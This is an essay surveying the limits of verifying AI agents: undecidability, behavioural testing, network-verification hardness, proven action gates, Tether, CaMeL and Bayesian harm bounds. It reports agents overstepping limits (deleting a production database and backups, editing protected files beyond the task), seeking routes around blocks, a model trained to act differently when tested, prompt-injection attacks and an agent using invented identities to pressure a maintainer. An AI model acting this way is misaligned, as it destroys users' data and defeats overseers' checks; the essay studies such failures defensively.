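| Rule | Can a gate eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
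| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A gate can confirm that a program breaks a prohibition by running it until it does. It cannot confirm that every safe program is safe, because "solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing" is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, which the gate cannot always determine. To check secrecy, the gate has to compare two runs of the program, one for each value of the secret. It cannot always confirm that the secret is kept, because outputs that match so far may differ later. It cannot always confirm a leak either, because a run that has published less than the other may only be slower. The gate also cannot always confirm whether a program follows or breaks the third rule, that every request eventually gets an answer, because a program that answers today's request may ignore a later one, and a request that has waited for a year may still be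 answered.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program, a line or two long, that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is an open problem. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any ordinary test, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

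More generally, a gate can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record can establish it regardless of what the program does afterwards. "Makes a backup before its first deletion" is such a rule, but "never deletes a live table" is not. Pérez-Acle sensibly advises people who need certificates to write rules that require a visible act, but the act may be a poor substitute for what they care about. Making a backup, for example, may not protect the data. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the latest backups along with the production database.

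No rulebook, however long, can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would perform the forbidden operation and the approval would be wrong. So the rulebook never approves it, the search never ends, and the program never does anything forbidden. The code for this safe program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

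### Time limits and lists of safe programs

Time limits make every one of these rules checkable. A gate can find out whether a program performs the forbidden operation within a million steps by running it for that long in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no gate can always be right and also be much faster than this on every program. For any gate, he constructs a short program that runs the gate on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gate predicted. If the gate finishes early, it is wrong about that program. A quick gate can avoid errors only by declining to judge some programs.

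Limiting memory helps even less. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states, so in principle a checker could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. But just 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A gate does not have to judge every program. It can work from a list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, as long as it can check whether a program is on the list. The list can leave out other safe programs. Some computer systems already work this way. The eBPF verifier admits extensions to the core of an operating system only when it can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, which is much easier to check than to find.

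However, the gate also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small model programs, using a crude list that admitted only those with no forbidden operations. The list admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. These figures are not a limit set by the theorem, because a more sophisticated list would admit more of the safe programs. Whether a company can accept the rejections depends on how much of its agent's work fits the list, and a short list may be enough if most of that work is routine.

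### Random programs and programs written against the checker

These theorems are about the worst case, and Pérez-Acle also used simulations to study ordinary programs. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested each for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. With an 8-step test, the share of unsafe programs that passed rose from zero among the shortest programs to 30.2% among the longest. A 32-step test missed at most 0.2% at any length, a 64-step test missed two programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs whose true behaviour he could not establish.

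Even the longest tests for the secrecy rule wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. The rejected programs published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so the output for one secret was always ahead of the output for the other when the test stopped.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle tested each of eight checkers on a program designed to contradict it, at eight different time limits. The checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

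Real agents do not write random code, so the 1.6% figure does not show how often they misbehave. The contrast between the two experiments is more useful. An agent that mistakes a live table for a copy has no reason to disguise the deletion, so a simple check of its code may catch it if the rule lists the live tables. An agent that follows hostile text, or treats the check as an obstacle, is closer to the adversarial case. The agents in Anthropic's incidents were perhaps in between. Some looked for another route when one was blocked, but they were not writing code to contradict a particular checker.

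### The argument from finite evidence

Pérez-Acle's gate can read the program, but people who test a large AI model learn about it mostly by watching what it does. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that such observation can never show that a model is safe. He compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that. The two models would behave identically before that date, and the same argument works with any later date.

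Mistaken beliefs provide a less contrived example. One agent never deletes live data, while another does so only when it mistakenly believes that it is in a simulation. The two behave identically in every test where that belief does not arise, so a company that has run only such tests cannot tell which one it has.

Arvan is right as a point of logic, but his argument applies to everything that people learn from experience. If a bridge has carried traffic for fifty years, that record is also consistent with the bridge collapsing next week. Engineers prefer the simpler hypothesis that it will keep standing, because they know how bridges work and have no reason to expect a sudden change. Arvan therefore needs a reason to treat models differently, and his is that they can recognise tests and give the responses they expect testers to want.

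Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this reason into a theorem. It assumes that testers see an agent's behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the behaviour may depend on clues about whether the agent is being tested, and that two possible agents behave identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Any given set of test results is then equally likely from either agent, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

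The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two such agents are possible, it is hardly surprising that the tests cannot separate them. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. He also shows that such an agent is easy to make. He used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same signal was only implicit.

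He then derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and real use. Let *I* be the amount of information, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested. Then the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is zero, the agent behaves the same in both. If *I* is 0.005 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. To bring the limit below one in a hundred thousand, roughly the rate the database company needs, *I* would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. Real work differs from tests in many visible ways, so testers are unlikely to get *I* close to that low.

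All of this limits what anyone can learn from behaviour alone. Arvan argues that the same limit applies to research on models' internal workings, because researchers can observe those in only a tiny fraction of possible situations too. That may well be true of a large neural network, but not of every program. Nobody needs to test a program that loads a number and returns it, because anyone who reads its two instructions can see that it does nothing else.

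### How hard it is to check a neural network

A single pass through a neural network always halts because it consists of a fixed number of simple calculations. The halting problem therefore doesn't rule out checking one pass, but the check may still take impossibly long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for a very large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

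In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) collects several results of this kind. Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. (A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) For one idealised kind of transformer, the design behind today's language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far harder.

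Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that adding a little random noise to a network's parameters does not in general make the hard cases easy. Some people had hoped it would, because they thought these cases depended on exact coincidences between the parameters. He turns a logic formula into a network whose highest possible output is one third of the largest number of the formula's clauses that can be true together. Proving that the output stays below a certain level then amounts to proving that the clauses cannot all be true. He uses formulas in which either all the clauses can be true or at least a tenth must be false. The gap in highest possible output between these two cases grows with the size of the formula, so small random changes to the network almost never alter the answer.

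Soltanalian assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that some NP problems have no fast algorithm, even a randomized one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that several checks on ReLU networks are NP-hard. It also concludes that brute-force methods, which go through every region where the network behaves linearly, are essentially the best possible. That conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The NP-hardness results stand, but whether methods much faster than brute force exist is again an open question.

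Hardness results show that, if their assumptions hold, every method will be slow on some networks. They do not show that a particular network is one of those. Soltanalian says that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to check. A company needs to check only the network it uses, but it cannot assume that this network is easy to check. To get a guarantee, it has to run the check and see whether it finishes.

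### The proofs in *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that five independent lines of proof show that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. One of the proofs is sound but narrow, and several of the others fail.

The sound proof concerns perfect safety. Yao takes a logic formula and builds an agent that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The agent is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input, and checking that is known to be hard. Yao says the result also holds when some errors are acceptable, but the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻*ᵐ*, where *m* is the number of bits in the input. Since there are 2*ᵐ* possible inputs, a rate below that means no errors.

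Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of one in a billion, and that checking this rate is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers that rate only when the input has 29 bits or fewer. That allows at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Yao also claims that safe agents have "measure zero", which means that a network with randomly chosen settings would have zero probability of being safe. Yao defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the settings, calls a network safe if its margin is at least ε, and claims that an arbitrarily small change to the settings can always push the margin below ε. That is wrong for any network whose margin is greater than ε, because a small enough change will leave the margin above ε. All networks with settings close enough to that network's are therefore also safe,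 so the safe set does not have measure zero.

An experiment in the same paper points against the claim. Yao generated 50,000 simple agents at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) met a safety threshold. The threshold is not quite the theorem's standard, but random sampling would not hit a set of measure zero 186 times. Yao's argument that no finite amount of data can teach an agent to be safe relies on the same claim, so it fails too.

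Another theorem in the paper, that for any list of alignment techniques there is some agent none of them can make safe, has a simple counterexample. A technique could replace every agent with one that always gives a safe default answer, which would be safe, though useless. This leaves the paper's result about perfect safety, which is consistent with the other hardness results and adds little to them.

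### Why Großmann thinks alignment would not be enough

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, cannot be solved where it is defined, and would not keep society safe even if someone solved it. On the first point, he notes that people's values conflict and change, and that AI systems may help to change them. In one of his examples, an agent helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but an undiscovered pathogen may rely on almost the same binding. In that case, the agent's belief that the work is safe is mistaken, even though it reasoned well from everything known at the time. Inspecting the agent would not reveal the mistake, because the missing fact is not in the agent or in anyone's records.

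Großmann calls alignment "not solvable", but he means only that no one can guarantee it across open-ended use. He grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He relies on Alfonseca and colleagues and Yao, among many others, so parts of his case have the same limits as theirs. His point about scale does not depend on them. If an agent fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

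The claim that alignment is not sufficient rests on how systems interact. Großmann describes a study of software that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, which leads the software to send still more police, even though every record may be accurate. Similarly, an agent might help someone write a legitimate public comment, but a million such comments could overwhelm the office that has to read them.

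These are good reasons not to expect a guarantee about one agent to protect a whole society, but the guarantee would still be useful. A company that could be sure its agent would never delete a live table would have solved a real problem, even if the same agent contributed to other harms. Großmann himself treats technical alignment as a useful form of risk control that must work alongside institutions and laws.

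### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can check every possible AI system. But they argue that because developers choose what to build, they can start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. In particular, developers can build systems that always halt.

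If a system always halts and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, someone could in principle check its output for all 2^*L* inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a rough limit on what is practical. Ten characters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, so checking a language model this way is impractical.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a program takes an even number greater than 2, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it is not. The program halts on every input, but if the number can be arbitrarily large, proving the program safe on every input requires proving Goldbach's conjecture.

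Melo and colleagues prefer to check each output as the system produces it. A separate function, which they call a judge, replaces any output it finds unacceptable with a safe default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the model inside it has computed. But the judge can still be wrong, and a wrong label can cause errors in it as easily as in any other gate.

Agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop. The judge may accept each answer but reject the whole series of actions, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes the question answerable again, though not necessarily in a reasonable time.

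Gumbau Mezquita objects that such restrictions don't provide the guarantee that people want from a very general AI. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. But he argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems, or determine whether every system that rewrites itself will still be safe afterwards. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify an agent once and then let it change freely, but less so for a company that runs each new version only after it has passed its own check.

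So no method can certify every safe agent and reject every unsafe one. But developers can certify some agents for some properties if they design the agents to be checkable and accept that the check will refuse some safe actions. The database company has no general way to find out whether its agent will ever act on a false belief. It may still be able to prove the narrower guarantee about its listed tables, because the permission system that enforces that guarantee is far smaller and simpler than the agent.

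## The view that actions can be bounded whatever the agent believes

A company can protect a list of database tables without predicting what its agent will do. It can put a gate between the agent and the database and prove that the gate refuses every command that would remove one of those tables. If the proof assumes nothing about which commands the agent sends, it holds whether the agent is careful, mistaken, hijacked or malicious. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) develops this idea into a theorem. It compares such a gate to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity and shut the reactor down even when active control fails.

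Like the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, the gate avoids the halting problem because it checks one action at a time.

### A database agent with four actions

In Moon and Varshney's method, an agent can act only through typed actions, which are requests in a few fixed forms with blanks to fill in. Suppose the company gives its database agent four typed actions and keeps a protected list of production tables.

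| Action the agent can request | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Read(*t*) | Shows table *t* to the agent |
| Copy(*t*, *u*) | Copies *t* into a new table *u* if no table has that name yet; otherwise does nothing |
| Delete(*t*) | Removes *t* if it is not on the protected list; otherwise does nothing |
| Ask(*q*) | Sends the question *q* to the owner |

The condition on copying is needed because a rule about deletion alone would not prevent the agent from destroying a live table by copying another table over it.

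A boundary event is whatever the gate does to the outside world in response to a request, such as removing a table. A refusal counts as a boundary event with no effect. The policy restricts only these events, so the agent may request anything.

Let *T* be the set of tables that exist and *P* the protected list. The company wants every protected table to exist at all times, that is, *P* ⊆ *T*. This holds at the start. Suppose it holds before some action. Read and Ask leave *T* unchanged, Copy can only add to it, and Delete removes a table only if it is not in *P*. None of the four changes *P*. So *P* ⊆ *T* still holds after the action and, by induction, after any number of actions.

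This argument doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that a table is a copy, or on how bad it considers the loss of live data. If an agent is 99.999% sure that the live bookings table is a copy, it can send Delete(bookings) any number of times and the table won't be deleted. The same is true of an agent that knows the table is live and doesn't care.

### From a policy to running software

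So far the proof is about a table of four rules, but the real gate is a program, and programs often differ from their descriptions. Moon and Varshney extend the proof to the program with a technique called refinement. They treat both the short description, or abstract model, and the program as systems that move from state to state. In state *s*, an action *a* produces a boundary event *e* and a new state *s*′. Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is the claim that a step of the abstract model obeys the policy, and Φ(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is the matching claim about the program.

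The theorem needs two things. The abstract model must satisfy Π at every step for every possible sequence of actions, as the four-action model does. The program must also refine the model, which involves three conditions:

- The program and the model start in corresponding states.
- From corresponding states, whatever the program does in response to an action, the model can also do in response to the same action, with a corresponding event and a corresponding new state.
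- Whenever the model's step satisfies Π, the program's matching step satisfies Φ.

It follows that Φ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i* of the program, for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, and so on. Every run of the program has a matching run in the model with the same actions, because the starting states correspond and, by refinement, each step of the program has a matching step in the model. Every step of the model's run satisfies Π, so by the last condition every step of the program's run satisfies Φ.

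Suppose the database treats "Bookings" and "bookings" as one table, but the gate's program compares names letter by letter. The program will then sometimes remove a protected table when the model would not. If the engineers included the database's treatment of names in their account of the program, refinement fails and the proof checker rejects the proof. If they left it out, the proof succeeds and the company can still lose the table.

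The theorem therefore protects real tables only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the typed actions and appears in the proof as a boundary event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a whole storage volume. A gate that handled only commands about tables would not have prevented this if the agent could still reach the hosting company some other way. Faults in operating systems and hardware can also break the assumption.

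Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already allows for every possible action, but less clearly true of the deployed system, because a more capable agent is more likely to come across an effect that the engineers left out.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. A framework passes a model's outputs to its tools. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In the Dafny code, the AI model is a procedure with no body that returns a typed action, so the checker has to consider every typed action it could return. PocketFlow's interface had four kinds of action. The policy had three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, may call only tools on an approved list, and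 must stop after a fixed number of steps.

Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney ran this program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Their trusted base includes the policy, the Dafny checker and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the model's output into a typed action, but not the model, its training or its instructions.

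Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs. Dafny rejects wrong proofs, so the greater danger is a weak specification, which can be proved without protecting anything. To reduce this risk, Moon and Varshney hid the program from the model that wrote the safety properties, so it could not simply restate what the program already did. Before the final proof, they also checked that each specification was well-formed Dafny, that verification failed when they removed the proof's main content (a specification that still passes imposes no real requirement), and that verification failed when a language model inserted a plausible mistake into the proof.

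One specification, for an agent that looks up documents, passed all three checks even though nothing in it checked the documents. The template for the safety properties had a place for tool calls but none for documents. Without access to the program, the model writing the properties treated each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools covered documents as well. When Moon and Varshney gave it access for comparison, it correctly distinguished documents from tool calls and left that part of the template empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true only because there were no tool calls. Similarly, the database company could prove that every table in its record of deletions was unprotected while its program never wrote anything in the record. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something.

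Dafny checked the proofs for each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Producing the specifications and proofs took 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Moon and Varshney measured what building the gate required, but not how many tasks an agent completes behind it.

### The gate must know which table is live

Even a gate with a proof can fail if the company's records are wrong. If an engineer creates a production table and forgets to add it to the protected list, the gate will let the agent delete it, even though the theorem is still true. Relying on the records is still usually better than relying on the agent's belief, because people can inspect and correct the records, which do not change from one run of the agent to the next.

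The company could reverse the rule, so that the agent may delete only tables it created itself with Copy. A gap in the records then leads to a refusal instead of a lost table. But the agent has to ask about every old test copy that somebody else made, a loss of 0.1 each time in the earlier example.

The gate could also respond to Delete(*t*) by moving the table to a holding area for 30 days, which doesn't require knowing which table is live. If having to restore a live table subtracts 2 from the agent's payoff instead of 1,000, an agent that is rightly 98% sure gains 0.98 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.94 on average by deleting, more than the 0.9 it gets by asking. The company still loses the data if nobody misses the table within 30 days.

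### Agents that can run any command

Four actions are enough for tidying a database but not for programming. Programming agents usually have a command line, where one command can start a script that reads, changes and sends anything. Moon and Varshney accept that if one of the typed actions is "run this command", their guarantee is only as strong as the control over that action.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover a guarantee for such agents by observing what each command does. Tether runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, holds back any network requests, and records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system. It translates these calls into 11 basic actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the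 network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Tether also keeps labels on files. In the main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website, but not the company's list of servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list over it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second because copying the list also carried its "sensitive" label over to the report. Tether cannot always track exactly how data moves inside a program, so it assumes that a script that reads one file and then writes another has moved data between them.

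Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved seven properties of it in Lean, another language with a proof checker. One is that secret data never reaches the agent if the agent has seen none at the start. Another is that no allowed action alters a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions. The proofs cover any number of actions, but not the translation from system calls to basic actions. The researchers tested that translation with randomly generated commands and with an agent instructed to get past Tether. At first this agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts. After the researchers fixed the faults it exposed, it succeeded in none, which is encouraging but not a proof.

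They then replayed recorded runs of programming and system administration agents. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs that it could model, and it wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model to decide which actions to allow, stopped 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave auto mode the same policy in writing, it stopped 89.2% of the harmful runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones. These results probably overstate Tether's performance a little, because its developers refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks.

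In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file when its task did not call for it. Sistla and colleagues consider those refusals correct, and the edits are the kind of overstepping that Zhang and colleagues measured. Another 17 false alarms came from broad searches that happened to open secret files. Recording system calls also slowed the experiments considerably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest faster tools for wider use.

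Tether can't yet help the database agent much. It can detect and block a connection to a database, but it doesn't model what happens inside the database, so it can't distinguish deleting a test copy from deleting a live table. Blocking every connection would protect the bookings table but also prevent the agent from doing its work.

### Checking the permissions themselves

The policy prover in NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system that runs agents in sandboxes, checks whether the permissions in a policy stay within a boundary set by an operator, for example that the agent may never write to the production server. It either proves that they do or finds a specific action that would exceed the boundary. This is useful when permissions come from several places and their combined effect is unclear.

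As Sistla and colleagues point out, OpenShell's prover checks each action separately. It would not rule out a harmful series of permitted steps, such as copying a sensitive file and then uploading the copy. It also analyses a model of the permissions, so its results depend on the sandbox enforcing them correctly.

Such a check is most valuable when an agent can influence its own permissions. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, an agent can propose a narrow change to its network policy after OpenShell refuses a request, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal. An agent with a false belief will propose changes that seem reasonable given that belief, and it may convince the developer. But whether the change stays within the operator's boundary does not depend on what either of them believes.

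### Tracking where data came from

An agent can also pick up a false belief from hostile text, such as a web page stating that the owner has approved a deletion. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a design that limits what such text can do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains how it works. One model writes a program for the user's task before seeing any outside data. Another model reads the outside data, but it can only return values to the program and cannot use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks this before sensitive actions. For example, it might refuse to send money to an account number that came from a stranger's email.

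The database company could use this method to restrict which evidence can lead to a deletion. For example, it might let the agent delete a table only if the owner or the company's register has identified it as a copy. The word "test" in a table's name would not count, since anyone could have put it there. However, the method catches a false belief only if it came from data labeled untrusted. If the planning model assumes that the table is a copy and writes the deletion into its program, the assumption has no such label.

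CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found ways for information to escape the tracking. They therefore designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean that secret inputs cannot affect the probabilities of a program's public outputs, leaving aside what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. Untrusted inputs likewise cannot affect trusted outputs unless the program explicitly overrides a label, an override they call endorsement. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a task.

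Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they built in LLMbda, by running each three times on 16 simulated banking tasks. The table shows how many of each agent's 48 runs succeeded when nobody was attacking it.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | – | 18 |
| Randori, endorsement allowed | 36 | 36 | 31 |
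| Randori, no endorsement | – | 30 | 26 |

There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are wide, and the differences between Randori and unchecked CaMeL may well be due to chance. The large drop when CaMeL's checks are on is more credible, because a different system with similar checks fell from 15 to 8 out of 21 on workplace messaging tasks. But no attacks succeeded in the runs that CaMeL completed with its checks on.

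Randori with endorsement resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent paid because it took the file to be genuine. A rule about where data came from can prevent this only by forbidding payments based on any such file, which would also block the user's task.

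*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies a related restriction before the agent's code runs. The agent writes in a restricted version of the language Scala, and the compiler rejects code that tries to use files or the network without having been given access. Garby and colleagues report that this system resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in the same family of tests.

All these methods need actions with a known meaning. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking lack such actions, because a click at the same position may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what the screen shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL for these agents but left out its rules about data. The planning model must write a complete plan before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear there.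 On a standard set of computer tasks, the adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

The plan fixes which actions are possible, but a misleading screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch. Under the plan "delete the table if the screen shows it is a test copy", a false label is enough to trigger a deletion that the planner approved in advance.

### Harm through permitted actions

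The main objection to bounding actions is that much of the harm an agent can do breaks no rule a gate could check. Moon and Varshney's theorem applies to rules about actions, their arguments, boundary events and the state of the system. Whether a statement is deceptive or advice is bad depends on what the words mean, which Moon and Varshney accept their method does not cover.

Even the agent with four actions has this problem, because one of them is Ask. The agent can write to the owner that the bookings table is an unused copy and should be deleted. If the owner believes it and deletes the table from his own account, the data is lost even though all of the gate's guarantees held. This can happen without the agent lying, since it may believe the false claim itself.

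Agents with wider permissions have more such opportunities. A programming agent can add a harmful change to a file it is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 22% to 28% of the benchmark runs outside their main test required someone or something to judge the content. Mythos 5 used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, partly by sending messages, which many agents must do for their work.

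Moon and Varshney reply that the gravest harms have to cross the boundary. An agent must act outside itself to steal a model's weights, make an irreversible payment, destroy files or disable monitoring. They write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." This reply is strong when no legitimate task needs the dangerous effect, because the company can then leave out the action that produces it. A database agent, for example, has no need to upload tables to unknown websites, so nobody has to decide which uploads would be acceptable.

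The reply is weaker when the dangerous effect is part of the job. A payments agent has to pay people, and a fraudulent invoice may differ from a genuine one only in facts that the gate does not have. The company can still limit the damage without those facts. If the gate allows no more than $500 in payments a day, a deceived agent can lose at most $500 a day.

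## The view that a cautious predictor can block harmful actions

Some researchers want to build a cautious predictor, a system with no goals of its own that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and have it check every action an agent proposes. A gate would block any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold, which for the database company would again be about one in ten thousand. A payment gate that cannot distinguish a fraudulent invoice from a genuine one could use the predictor's estimate to decide whether to block the payment.

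The predictor is separate from the agent because the agent's goal of finishing its task can bias its beliefs, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5. A predictor with no goal served by the deletion avoids this source of bias, though it can still be wrong. Unlike a verified gate, it could also cover harms that nobody has written a rule for. However, the company gets a guarantee about probabilities instead of a proof that the table will survive.

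### Competing theories about a table

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to limit the risk of an action without knowing which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it always adopts the highest estimate, it will never underestimate the risk, but a single far-fetched theory can block any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take account of how plausible each theory is.

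Suppose the database company thinks a table could be an unused copy, a copy that a billing program reads, or a live table with a misleading name. Before looking at the evidence, it gives these theories probabilities, called priors, of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It then finds that no program has touched the table for a month. The probability of this is 1 if the table is an unused copy, 0.06 if a billing program reads it, and 0.0015 if it is live.

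Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the evidence under that theory, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The products are 0.6, 0.012 and 0.0003, so the updated probabilities, or posteriors, are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0005.

Suppose deleting the table would cause harm with probability 0.0001 if it is unused, 0.5 if the billing program reads it, and 0.8 if it is live (the company might still recover it from a backup). The average of these probabilities, weighted by the posteriors, is about 1%. But if the billing program reads the table, the real risk is 50%, and the average understates it almost fiftyfold.

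### Why the true theory rarely becomes implausible

A cautious predictor can ignore only theories that are unlikely to be true. Misleading evidence may lower the true theory's probability for a while, but Bengio and colleagues show that the probability is unlikely ever to fall very far.

Let *W* be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, so that *W* rises when the true theory looks less plausible. When an observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by *p*\*(*z*) / *p̄*(*z*), where *p*\*(*z*) is the probability that the true theory gave to *z* and *p̄*(*z*) is the average over all the theories, weighted by their current posteriors. *W* is therefore multiplied by the inverse, *p̄*(*z*) / *p*\*(*z*). Since observations really do occur with the probabilities *p*\*(*z*), the expected new value of *W* is

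Σ *p*\*(*z*) × *W* × *p̄*(*z*) / *p*\*(*z*) = *W* × Σ *p̄*(*z*) ≤ *W*.

The sum covers every observation that the true theory allows, and the probabilities *p̄*(*z*) add up to at most 1. So *W* never rises on average, whatever has happened so far.

A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1 in *k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting value, a result known as Ville's inequality. Bengio and colleagues compare *W* to the price of a share. If a share had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its current price, buying it and selling at that higher price would make money on average. That is impossible if the share's price never rises on average.

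If the true theory has a prior of 0.2, *W* starts at 5. For the posterior to fall to 0.01, *W* would have to reach 100, which is 20 times its starting value. The chance that this ever happens is at most 5%. In general, for any small probability δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This holds even if the observations depend on one another, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

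### From plausibility to a bound on harm

Write *h*\* for the true probability that an action causes harm. Let π\* be the prior of the true theory and *q*\* its current posterior. For every theory *i* on the list, let *qᵢ* be its posterior and *hᵢ* the probability of harm that it predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, *q*\* is at least δπ\*, so

*h*\* = *q*\**h*\* / *q*\* ≤ *q*\**h*\* / (δπ\*) ≤ max (*qᵢhᵢ*) / (δπ\*).

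The last step holds because the true theory is on the list, which makes the largest product *qᵢhᵢ* at least as large as *q*\**h*\*. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak harm probability bound. It holds simultaneously for every possible action at every moment, so an agent cannot defeat it by proposing many actions until the bound fails for one of them.

The company does not know which theory is true, so it uses the smallest prior on its list, 0.2. With δ at 0.05, the divisor is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

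| Theory | Posterior | Probability that deletion causes harm | Posterior × harm ÷ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
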